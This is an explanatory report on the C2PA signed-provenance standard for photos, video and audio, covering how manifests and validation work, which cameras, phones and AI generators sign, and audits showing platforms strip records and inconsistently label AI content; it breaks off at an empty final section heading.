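# Why signed provenance for photos, video and audio has been slow to spread, and what that means for attesting AI output

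## How signed provenance for media works

Signed provenance records where a photo, video or sound recording came from and what happened to it afterwards. The camera or program that makes the file attaches a record of its origin, and programs that edit the file later add their own entries. Each signs its entry with a cryptographic key, so anyone who checks the file can detect a later change to the content or the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Most large technology companies back the standard, but few published images carry a record, and platforms usually remove the records that exist.

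### Where the standard came from

C2PA drew on two older projects. Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 so that creators could attach their name and an edit history to their work. The BBC and Microsoft were working on certified news, a way for readers to check that a clip under a broadcaster's name came from that broadcaster. That work grew into the Project Origin Alliance. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the May 2025 edition of the technical specification, credits both groups with scenarios and requirements. Their aims differed slightly, with the first focused on a file's history and the second on the publisher's identity. That difference still shows in the standard, mostly in whose name goes on the signature.

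Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft founded C2PA in February 2021 with the chip companies Arm and Intel and the photo-verification firm Truepic, according to AgentWiki. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony joined later. C2PA is now a project of the Linux Foundation. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) put its size at over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. For its fifth anniversary, C2PA (2026) announced more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications. AgentWiki gives the same figure for the membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, so the number probably reflects supporters more than working products.

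C2PA released version 1.0 of the specification in December 2021 and dates version 2.3, which added live video and plain text, to December 2025. The most important change for what follows came in version 2.0, in January 2024, when C2PA stopped including people and organisations among the standard's "actors" and began writing the core standard around the hardware and software that do the signing.

### In the camera

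A press photographer might photograph a flooded street, then crop and retouch the picture on a laptop. A newspaper publishes it, and a reader copies it to a social platform. C2PA's explainer for general readers describes a very similar case as one of the needs behind the standard.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera builds a manifest, which is the signed package that C2PA attaches to a file. It consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is one statement about the file. For the flood picture, the assertions might give the make of the camera and the lens, include a thumbnail, and list one action, "created". C2PA has 20 standard assertions and lets companies define their own. An ordinary manifest must include two standard assertions, the list of actions and the hard binding, which ties the manifest to this exact file.

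The hard binding is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes any amount of data and returns a short number of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, one of the functions that C2PA allows). If a single bit of the data changes, the number is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The manifest usually sits inside the image file, and a file cannot contain its own hash, so the camera leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation and records which range it skipped.

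The claim then ties everything together. Write H for the hash function. The camera works in this order:

1. It computes b = H(image bytes) and stores b in the hard-binding assertion.
2. It computes a₁ = H(assertion 1), a₂ = H(assertion 2) and so on, for every assertion in the manifest.
3. It lists a₁, a₂, … in the claim, together with the name of the software or device that made the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.

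If a forger changes one pixel, b no longer matches the image. The forger can write a new b into the assertion, but then the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Correcting the claim breaks the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

A C2PA signature covers the whole manifest, but the signer vouches only for the "created" assertions in it. "Gathered" assertions come from somewhere else, such as a caption that the photographer typed in. For example, a camera maker that signs a photo's manifest vouches for the GPS position only if the camera copies it into a created assertion. If the position is only in the photo's ordinary metadata, the hash may still protect it against later changes.

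To check the signature, a reader's software needs the public key that matches the camera's private key, and some reason to believe the key belongs to a camera. Both come in a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority (a company that vets applicants) states whose key it is. Websites use the same type of certificate (X.509) for secure connections. C2PA keeps its own trust list of authorities whose certificates its validators must accept. The authorities issue these certificates to hardware and software, so the photographer's name is not part of the signature. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, describes a separate, optional assertion that lets a person prove control of an identity and state their role in making the picture.

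The last element is an optional trusted time-stamp. The camera sends a hash of its signature to an outside time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs both and sends them back. This proves that the camera's signature existed by then, but not when the photo was taken. If the camera is offline, C2PA allows someone to add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. In C2PA's example of a camera photo, the manifest stays valid indefinitely, which is true only of manifests with a time-stamp.

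### In the editing program

Cropping and retouching change the image bytes, so the camera's hard binding no longer matches the new file. The editing program writes a second manifest, with a fresh hash and its own signature, and copies the camera's manifest into the file beside it. The second manifest refers to the first as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for earlier material that went into a file. Here the ingredient is a parent, the photo before editing. An ingredient can also be a component, such as one clip in a longer video, or an input, such as the prompt for an image generator.

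The new list of actions begins with "opened", which points to the ingredient, followed by the crop and the retouching. C2PA's guidance for implementers recommends a new manifest only at significant moments such as capture or export, because signing takes effort and long chains are harder to check. One manifest therefore covers the whole editing session. Its list of actions may be incomplete, because a third-party filter can make changes that the editing program does not detect. C2PA defines a code for flagging this.

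After this step, the finished file contains the camera's manifest but not the camera's original pixels, so nobody who receives the file can recompute the first hash. C2PA's explainer acknowledges this limitation. Its remedy is for the editing program to validate the original when it opens the file and write the result into the new manifest. A newspaper reader can still check that the camera's signature is genuine, but has to trust that the editing program properly checked the link between the camera's original and the retouched version and recorded the result accurately.

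Programs that do not support C2PA leave gaps in the record. If the photographer crops the picture in such a program and then opens it in one that does support C2PA, no manifest records the crop. C2PA treats the next signer as implicitly vouching for the crop, which seems to assume too much, since the signing software has no record of it. The validation result in the new manifest should at least show that the photo no longer matched its hash when it was opened, so a careful reader could tell that something had changed, but not what.

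People sometimes need to remove information from a record, such as a photo's location when it can endanger a source. C2PA allows a later signer to remove an assertion from an ingredient's manifest if the new claim notes the removal. The note gives the type of the removed assertion but not its content. Nobody may remove the list of actions or the hard binding this way.

### On the newspaper's website

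The newspaper's publishing system adds a third manifest. If the system shrinks the picture for the web, it writes a standard manifest with a new hash and lists the retouched photo as the parent. If the pixels stay the same, it can write a lighter "update manifest", which adds the action "published" and relies on the existing hash. Either way, the file holds a chain of three signed manifests. A validator starts from the last one, called the active manifest.

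Readers mostly want to know that a picture came from a particular newspaper. C2PA's explainer says the core specification does not directly deal with the identity of people or organisations and leaves that to extensions. The newspaper's name therefore appears in verifiable form only if the newspaper takes an extra step, such as adding an identity assertion. Otherwise, the reader may learn only which publishing software signed the file. The explainer still gives the impression that the check is simple, because it also says that a reader who knows a publisher can use Content Credentials to confirm that a picture came from it. The news organisations whose work led to C2PA got less from version 2.0 than the camera and software companies did.

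### What a validator checks

A validator is software that reads a manifest and reports whether it holds up. C2PA prescribes the checks but not their order. For the newspaper's picture they amount to the following:

- **Location.** The validator looks for the manifest inside the file, and failing that at a linked address. If an image contains two competing sets of manifests, it treats the image as having none.
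- **Certificate.** It follows the signer's certificate back to an authority on a trust list and checks that the certificate permits this kind of signing.
- **Signature.** It tests the signature against the claim, using the public key in the certificate.
- **Time.** It checks that the signing fell within the certificate's lifetime, going by the trusted time-stamp if there is one and by today's date if there is not.
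- **Revocation.** It looks for evidence that the authority had withdrawn the certificate. The answer may already be in the manifest, stored there at signing. An online query is optional, since it can reveal to an outsider which file someone is looking at.
- **Assertions.** It recomputes the hash of each assertion, compares it with the claim, and rejects a manifest that lacks a compulsory assertion or contains an unlisted one.
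- **Ingredients.** It works back through the publishing system's, the editing program's and the camera's manifests, without being able to test the older hard bindings.
- **Content.** It recomputes the hash of the picture itself and compares it with the hard binding.

Time-stamps and revocation have both turned out to have flaws in practice.

Validation has three grades. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if, in addition, the signature matches, the signing fell within the certificate's lifetime, and the validator found no revocation. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list. Anyone can generate a key and write a certificate for it, so a manifest that is valid but not trusted shows little more than that somebody signed the file.

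### Intact, signed and true

People who ask whether a photo is "verified" often conflate three questions: whether the record is intact, who signed it, and whether the content is true. The hashes and the signature show whether anyone has altered the record or the picture since the last signing. The certificate identifies the signer, as long as the signer has kept its private key safe. C2PA's security notes assume that attackers do not have signing keys, but acknowledge that they may try to steal them.

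The manifest does not establish whether the content is true. The caption on the flood picture may name the wrong town, somebody may have staged the scene, or the camera may have photographed a print of an older picture. In each case the camera signs as usual and every check passes. An AI-generated image can also pass every check, with an assertion that correctly names a generative model as its source, even though the scene never existed.

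C2PA's explainer disclaims any judgement on whether the provenance data is true, which goes further than disclaiming the truth of the picture. If an assertion reads "created by a camera", validation shows that a particular party signed those words and that they have not changed since. Readers have to decide whether to believe the words based on how much they trust the signer.

C2PA's terminology can mislead viewers. It defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. Its explainer describes a hypothetical badge marking a picture and its provenance as "authentic and intact". Someone who has not read the definition could easily take that badge to mean that the events in the picture really happened.

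### On the social platform

When a reader copies the picture to a social platform, the file passes through software that the newspaper does not control. Platforms commonly shrink and recompress images. If the platform's software supports the standard, it can write a fourth manifest with the newspaper's version as the ingredient. If it does not, the new file may have no manifest, or it may keep the old one with a hash that no longer matches. It is hard to tell the cause from the mismatch alone, because slight recompression, a swapped face, and the wrong manifest attached to an untouched photo all produce one.

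C2PA's design makes tampering visible to anyone who checks, but people can remove a file's manifest entirely, and the file then looks just like one that never had a manifest. C2PA's security notes state that the technology "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests. Its step-by-step account describes the manifest travelling with the file across social media and news sites, "ensuring that the provenance information remains intact". This is what C2PA hopes will happen, and the questions and answers later in the same document say that people can remove the record.

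For that reason, a missing record proves nothing. The photographer's camera may not support the standard, the photographer may have turned the feature off for safety, or a platform or forger may have stripped the manifest. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and advises against assuming anything from the absence alone. Suppose that 98 of every 100 genuine news photos lack a record, and that all fakes lack one. Finding no record then multiplies the odds that a photo is fake by only 100/98, or about 1.02. If only 5 of every 100 genuine photos lacked one, the same finding would multiply the odds by 20. Viewers can therefore learn more from a missing record when more genuine photos have one and keep it, which is a large part of why slow adoption matters.

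If the manifest has been removed, C2PA's soft binding provides a way to find it again from the picture itself. The binding can be an imperceptible watermark, which hides an identifier in the pixels, or a fingerprint, a short code computed from how the picture looks without changing the pixels. Both require someone, here the newspaper, to have already stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Software can then read the watermark in the platform's copy, or compute that copy's fingerprint, and look up the stored manifest. C2PA leaves it to others to run the repositories, and recommends that a person review fingerprint matches because fingerprints also find near matches. Watermarks vary in how well they survive editing and attack. Even a successful lookup does not restore the hard binding, since the recompressed copy still fails the hash check. The reader gets the newspaper's record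 of its own version, perhaps with a thumbnail, and has to judge by eye whether the two pictures are the same.

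## Which cameras, phones, editors and AI generators sign

A provenance record can reach a reader only if a device or program signed the file. By late 2026, photographers could buy cameras and phones that sign photos, and OpenAI and Google were signing the images their generators made. But the makers disagree about which pictures should get a record, and some camera owners have to apply for the signing function before they can use it.

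### Cameras

Leica released the M11-P, the first camera on sale with Content Credentials built in, in 2023. Sony, Nikon and Canon followed, though the order depends on what counts as support. *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, a mid-2025 overview by PetaPixel, dates the first support from Leica and Nikon to 2022 and from Sony and Fujifilm to 2024, with Panasonic only just joining C2PA. Yet Nikon (2025) called the Z6III, which gained signing through a firmware update in August 2025, the company's first product to support its authenticity service. PetaPixel's 2022 date probably refers to announcements and prototypes, and other lists of "supporting" brands may count these too.

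Owners of the Z6III have to do several things before the camera signs anything. They install the firmware, register with Nikon's cloud service, apply for a digital certificate and load it onto the camera. Nikon warns that the service may not be available in some countries, and that some restrictions on shooting apply while the function is on. If the photographer edits a picture in the camera itself, the edited version carries no provenance record. Nikon aims the service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust. A hobbyist has little reason to go through all this. (Nikon suspended the service within weeks, after a user got the camera to sign a false record.)

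Camera makers added signing to video later than to stills. Sony's 2025 PXW-Z300 was the first camcorder to support C2PA, according to the Japanese technology writer Kodera (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"). Sony has since extended video signing to some of its mirrorless cameras and to its Cinema Line. Kodera adds that broadcasters cannot get all their footage from such cameras. For example, much of their footage of sudden disasters comes from bystanders with phones.

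### Phones

Google and Samsung both brought C2PA to their phones in 2025. Google's Pixel 10 signs ordinary camera photos as well as edited ones. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits the Pixel 10 with bringing provenance to millions of people. At launch, Samsung's Galaxy S25 added a provenance record only to pictures the owner had edited with AI. PetaPixel called this a "backward approach", since the standard was originally meant to show that a photo is real.

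Under Samsung's approach, someone who photographed a flood with a Galaxy S25 had no signed record to back up the picture. The approach informs viewers about AI edits if the file reaches them intact, but it does little against deception because anyone who wants to hide an AI edit can strip the manifest.

PetaPixel proposes that people distrust every picture without a provenance record, so that nobody would need to mark AI images. Because so few genuine photos carry a record, people would then distrust almost every real photo online.

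### Apple's own system

Apple introduced photo signing with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, using its own system instead of C2PA. Apple Reference Image is an opt-in camera mode that produces a signed picture of what the sensor recorded. Apple (2026) criticises earlier systems for signing a photo only after the device's software has processed it. An attacker who controls that software, or who feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, can swap the picture before it is signed. Apple therefore has the sensor apply the first signature.

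Each sensor generates its own pair of keys on the factory line and never releases the private one, as Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains. Apple certifies the public key. From there the process runs as follows:

1. The photographer selects the mode, and the sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot change the pixels.
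2. The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture. The phone's security chip signs the few values that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom. Apple calls the resulting bundle a digital negative.
3. If the photographer wants a picture that people can look at, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data on them.
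4. The servers check the signature, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, and do the minimum of processing that raw data needs to become a photograph.
5. Apple signs the finished reference image.

Apple also records a time range for each capture. The phone fetches a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one, then fetches another after taking a photo. The capture happened between the times on those two tokens. C2PA's optional time-stamp gives only the latest possible capture time. A phone that has been offline for a day can still provide both ends of the range, but they will be at least a day apart.

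All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying it wanted to avoid giving photographers a public credential. This matters to people who photograph soldiers or police and could be in danger if someone linked their pictures. But everyone who relies on a reference image has to trust Apple.

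Gregory, who works at the human rights organisation WITNESS and contributed to C2PA's guiding principles, considers this the most reliable capture method so far for ensuring that a photo shows reality. It does seem to protect better against tampering inside the phone than signing after processing. But Gregory notes that Apple does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photos of a screen, a common trick. The owner can edit the main photo freely, and a viewer compares it with the reference image to see what changed. Unlike C2PA, Apple's system keeps no signed list of who made which edit, which a newspaper would need to document a picture's path from the camera to the page.

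Few people can use the mode so far. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. According to *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (Pogorelec, 2026), Apple did not offer it in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU cannot capture reference images. People with current Apple software can still view these images.

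*iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 27 October 2026) reported that the update puts Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark into pictures from Image Playground, Apple's image generator, and into some AI-edited photos. Apple's support page of 5 November lists five tools that add the watermark, according to KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos*. Three of them edit existing photos, so a beach photo gets the watermark if its owner uses one to remove a stranger, but not if the photo is left unedited. According to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026), the iPhone can't read the watermark itself, and Apple sends users to a website instead.

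Unless the owner has chosen Reference mode, an ordinary iPhone photo has nothing to show that it is real, while an AI-edited one has a watermark. Apple's default is similar to Samsung's, but uses different technology.

### AI generators

Not all AI companies sign their output, even though signing is easier for them than for camera makers. Their generators mostly run on their own servers, so one change can cover every user, and users don't have to install firmware or apply for a certificate.

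In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, released its second audit of AI labels. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its own generator, meta.ai. It may mark the files in some other way, but platforms that check them for a manifest will not find one. Google had become more consistent since the first audit in October 2025.

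David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the audit confirmed that voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". Meta's missing records support his view. Google's improvement is some evidence against it, although Google may have acted partly because laws on AI labels were approaching in several places.

Even if all three companies signed everything, someone who wants to deceive could choose an AI tool that leaves no mark, as Indicator acknowledges. Signing by the large companies mostly helps with pictures whose makers do not mind disclosure or have not thought about it.

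### Where the record breaks before publication

The flood picture described earlier went through an editing program and a publishing system that both supported the standard. Many newsrooms could not process a picture this way today.

The record can break when someone edits the file in a program without C2PA support, which either drops the manifest or leaves it with a hash that no longer matches. A program could also sign its own exports without reading the incoming manifest. The exported file would pass every check, but its history would begin at the edit, and readers couldn't tell that a camera had signed the original.

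For video, Adobe Premiere supports C2PA. Kodera reports that other editing tools, particularly the specialist programs for news, do not. A broadcaster that buys a signing camcorder can therefore lose the record as soon as someone edits the footage. Other systems must support C2PA too, including the archive that manages the footage, the video servers and the encoders. Broadcasters describe the goal as "glass to glass", from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. Broadcasters in Japan cannot yet achieve this, partly because they cannot carry the records in the broadcast signal.

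A publisher's content management system usually makes several smaller versions of each picture. A content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of a site's images close to its readers, may then re-encode them to save data. Re-encoding may remove the manifest, and if the manifest survives, its hard binding no longer matches the file. This happens after the last editor has looked at the file, so the newsroom may never notice. A publisher can avoid the problem by signing each version after resizing it, provided the network doesn't change the file afterward. If it does, the network has to sign the version it makes.

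### How many published images carry a record

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a project called Metawatch that fetches images from websites and checks each one for a manifest. By 1 July 2026, Metawatch had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*.

Thirteen of the 15 were valid. IPTC calls a manifest valid if it is intact, matches the image and comes from an issuer on IPTC's trust list, which is closer to what C2PA calls "trusted". Of the other two, one had an expired certificate, and the other had a genuine signature but the image had been changed after signing. IPTC names re-encoding by a delivery network as the typical cause of such changes.

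The list of signers is more discouraging than the percentage. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design program Canva two. No camera maker or news organisation appears on the list, though a camera's manifest could sit underneath one of Adobe's, since IPTC lists only one signer per image. Four of the images were on IPTC's own website, and these are presumably the four that IPTC signed. If so, OpenAI signed six of the other 11, which were on seven news sites, including Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, The Astana Times in Kazakhstan and Livedoor News in Japan. On this evidence, a reader of these sites who found a record was more likely to learn that a picture came from an AI company's tool than that it came from a camera.

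Metawatch's earlier runs found 4 images with a manifest on 19 May (0.09%), 5 on 3 June (0.10%) and 15 on 15 June (0.22%). The June increase is weak evidence that manifests are becoming more common, because the sample also grew by nearly 2,000 images, from about 5,000 on 3 June, judging by the percentages. One or two new sites could account for much of the rise.

IPTC's results page does not explain how it chose the sites, so it is hard to say what the 0.22% represents. If the 6,845 images were a random sample of news images, the true share would probably be between about 0.1% and 0.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because images from one site tend to pass through the same software and keep or lose their records together. But even if the true share were ten times higher than the measured one, only about 2% of images would have a record. A year earlier, PetaPixel spent two weeks using a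 browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displays Content Credentials on web pages. It found the extension mostly useless because almost no photos online had a record to display.

Nor can the count reveal why so few images have a record. Write c for the share of published photos that come from a device able to sign, s for the share of those taken with signing turned on, and k for the share of records that survive editing and publication. The share of published photos with a record is then c × s × k. Here are two invented cases:

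| | Able to sign (c) | Signing turned on (s) | Record survives (k) | Published with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cameras sign | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Many sign, but software removes the record | 50% | 40% | 1% | 0.2% |

Both cases fit IPTC's figure, but they need different remedies. If cameras sign only 2% of the photos, even perfect publishing software could not raise the total above 2%. If cameras sign 20%, publishers could raise the total a great deal without new cameras.

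### Newsrooms and the UK government

The Content Authenticity Initiative, which supports the standard, calls 2025 a turning point, citing the Pixel 10, Sony's camcorder, its growing membership and a new conformance programme for products. It describes Content Credentials as "no longer theoretical". That is fair and doesn't contradict IPTC, because the initiative counts products and members while IPTC counts pictures. A new product adds to IPTC's number only when people turn signing on and the record survives. IPTC's count may also miss some growth. People share most of their phone photos in messages and on social platforms, so a crawl of news sites would find few pictures from a Pixel 10.

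Newsroom projects have made some progress. On 13 October 2026 the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union held the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo, with help from the NHK Foundation and IPTC. Kodera, who covered the summit, reports that more of the still photos reaching broadcasters now arrive with C2PA records, and that this part of the system has begun to work in practice. Sony's Ci Media Cloud can display the records of stored footage. Sony and Reuters have also exhibited a workflow that takes signed live video to the editing stage almost in real time, but it is still some way from daily use, and specialist news editing software remains a gap in the system.

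Kodera lists five things broadcasters need to do: sign at capture, use the organisation's own identity, check what the content management system keeps, require C2PA support when buying equipment, and measure how many records survive the workflow. Measuring survival may be the most useful in the short run, because a broadcaster would learn its own value for the part of k that it controls and so know whether to spend money on cameras or software.

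Kodera also discusses Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced AI-made disinformation in wartime. He argues that people once hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but AI-generated footage has become so convincing that the task now is to sign what is real. If he is right, Samsung's and Apple's defaults have the wrong priority, since both mark AI edits and leave ordinary photos unmarked.

Governments also want to prove that their messages are genuine. On 6 October 2026 the UK government's communications service announced that it would test C2PA's Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. It wants the public, journalists and fact-checkers to be able to confirm that an item came from the government and that nobody has altered it misleadingly. They check by putting the file into a separate tool, such as Adobe's Inspect.

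The announcement describes Content Credentials as showing who created the content. The core standard does not guarantee that, so the government must ensure that its name appears in the record in verifiable form. The government is otherwise a good candidate for signing, because it controls its own publishing systems and people mainly want to know whether a message is official. A harder problem is that many people will see the message as a copy on a social platform, where the record may already be gone.

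## What happens to the record when a file is uploaded

Social platforms rarely show the exact file someone uploaded. They make smaller copies for different screens, compress them again and drop the metadata, usually including the provenance record. By late 2026 several platforms were reading the record first and using it to label AI content, but most of the original records were still lost.

### Why platforms remove it

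Platforms mostly remove provenance by accident. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*, a guide from a software firm, describes an automatic step that deletes all embedded metadata. A C2PA manifest is stored in the file with the camera settings and GPS position, so the step deletes it too. Removing metadata saves bandwidth and storage, and it protects people who don't realise that a photo of their living room contains its coordinates. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for a different photo authentication system, cites earlier work that attributes the removal to privacy at Facebook and to image compression at Twitter.

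The privacy reason also applies to C2PA records. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, retells a scenario from the human rights organisation WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA software because her distributors require it, and gives her name, email address and country during installation. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to journalists anonymously. The record could reveal who she is, so a platform that kept every record intact would expose people in her position.

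A platform that wants to keep the record has to sign a new manifest for each copy it recompresses, as a newspaper's publishing system does for a resized picture. It could remove a name or a location from the old record at the same time, which would protect privacy while preserving provenance. But signing requires the platform to maintain a certificate and guard a key, which is much harder than deleting everything.

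According to Makeinfluence, a marketing firm, the think tank RAND argued in June 2026 that C2PA depends on every step from capture to display following the standard, and that this is too much to expect when most platforms recompress everything. But recompression can't be the whole explanation, because at least one large delivery network already resizes images and signs the change into the record. Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and need only the will, though "tomorrow" is probably optimistic for a company that processes billions of files. Platforms' commercial motives also matter, and a later section covers them.

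### Four outcomes

An upload with a valid record can end in four ways:

| What the platform does with the record | What a viewer can learn from the post | What remains in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it and shows it | Who signed the file, and its recorded history | The record |
| Reads it, adds a label and discards it | Usually only that AI was involved | Usually nothing |
| Keeps it without showing it | Nothing, without a separate tool | The record |
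| Ignores it | Nothing | Usually nothing |

Google Messages is an example of the first. Since September 2026, its users have been able to check the history of photos, videos and audio files shared in a chat, according to The News International's *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo* (2026). LinkedIn is harder to classify. SoftwareSeni says it has an icon that opens a summary of the record, but a newspaper's test in 2025 found no record on a video posted there.

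According to Makeinfluence, most major platforms read the record and then discard it. Viewers can't check the resulting label or see which edits came before it. If someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no record to read. This approach also doesn't help genuine photos. The press photographer's flood picture has a camera's signature and no sign of AI, so a platform that looks only for AI discards the record without adding a label.

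Records that survive without being shown are more common on ordinary websites, where an image file may contain a manifest that the page doesn't display. Social platforms also sometimes read a record without showing the result, which for a viewer is no different from ignoring it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms use the data only internally.

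### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether platforms keep the record and whether they tell viewers anything. In October 2025, Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted it to eight large social platforms, using the default settings for a new post.

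None of the eight platforms kept the record or gave users a way to see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything. It labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

A test with one clip can't show how often each platform keeps the record, and a photo might have fared differently. Some of the platforms had never promised to support Content Credentials for video. Meta and Pinterest had spoken only of images, Snapchat had no apparent link to C2PA, and X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video using Content Credentials, so the result counts most against them. Still, none of the eight platforms kept the record, which is very unlikely to be chance.

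### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator's two audits tested labels on a larger scale. They did not check whether the record survived, so a platform that labelled the post after reading the record and then discarded the record counted as a success.

For the first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest had the highest labelling rate for images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool.

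In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test on the same five platforms with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). The result depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Part of the improvement came from Google's generators, whose C2PA data had become more consistent, giving platforms more to read. OpenAI's content had the best results, with LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelling all of it, according to IPTC.

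### How platforms missed Meta's images

Meta's generator was not adding C2PA manifests in March, but it did mark its images as AI-generated, using a standard value in Digital Source Type, a field in IPTC photo metadata. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put it inside a signed C2PA manifest. Meta's field gives the same information, but anyone can edit it without breaking a signature.

IPTC concluded from Indicator's results that Instagram checked the ordinary field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA data. Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the specification. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed Meta's images.

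This may fully explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%. LinkedIn recognised all the files from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta, while Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. If each company's tools supplied about a third of the test files, a platform that recognised files from two of the three would score about 67%. Both platforms would then have labelled every file whose format they could read.

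IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. This would be easy to do and would probably have raised several of the scores in March. It would not have helped Instagram, which labelled only some of Meta's own images even though it apparently read the right field.

### An easy case

These tests probably overstate how often platforms label the AI content that people encounter. The testers knew that every file was AI-generated, most files came from companies that mark their output, and nobody tried to remove the marks. Indicator says such files should be relatively easy to label. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, points out that even taking a screenshot can lose the C2PA record.

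For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts by ordinary users from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Of those, 400 came from searches for words such as "war", "explosion" and "politician", and 43 of the 400 were deepfakes under the researchers' reading of EU law. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform. The researchers counted a post as fake only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. When they uploaded fresh AI files themselves, the same four platforms labelled 61% of them.

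A viewer can therefore conclude little from a missing label. If a platform labels a share r of AI posts and never labels a genuine one, seeing no label multiplies the odds that a post is AI by 1 − r. At LinkedIn's rate in March, this factor is 0.33, which is useful evidence. At Instagram's rate it is 0.86, and for the deepfakes in the August sample it is 0.67.

The assumption that platforms never label genuine posts is generous, and the upload tests can't be used to check it because they included only AI content. None of the tests used a signed photo from a camera, and how platforms treat signed files from cameras remains largely untested. According to Adobe (2024), Google was looking at ways to tell YouTube viewers when a camera had captured a video.

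### Promises and replies

The platforms had volunteered to help users identify AI content. Meta said in February 2024 that it was important to help people know when a photorealistic image came from AI. LinkedIn made a similar commitment that May, as did Google in September. TikTok said it would be the first video-sharing platform to use Content Credentials, and that the credentials would stay on content after it was downloaded, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*. Meta joined C2PA's steering committee on 5 September 2024 (C2PA, 2024), and Pinterest promised labels for AI images in April 2025.

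When The Washington Post asked about its results, Google called Content Credentials one piece of its strategy and said adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not answer. Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said users must have access to how content was made and that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches".

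Indicator received a similar response to its first audit. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record, but they did not dispute the findings and described AI labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Parsons acknowledged that display on platforms was inconsistent and expected it to increase within months. The March audit partly confirmed this prediction.

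Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, asked companies to name any real technical obstacles so that others could help. Google and C2PA named none in their replies. Outsiders had to work out from test results that Meta's generator and LinkedIn's software were using different fields, which the two companies could have discovered by talking to each other.

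TikTok has been more open about the problem. In TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), published that November, the company acknowledged that labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. It said it would add an invisible watermark to videos from its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. Only TikTok can read this watermark, so it helps when a clip returns to TikTok but not when it moves to YouTube. (Watermarks as a backup are the subject of the next section.)

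### What has changed since March 2026

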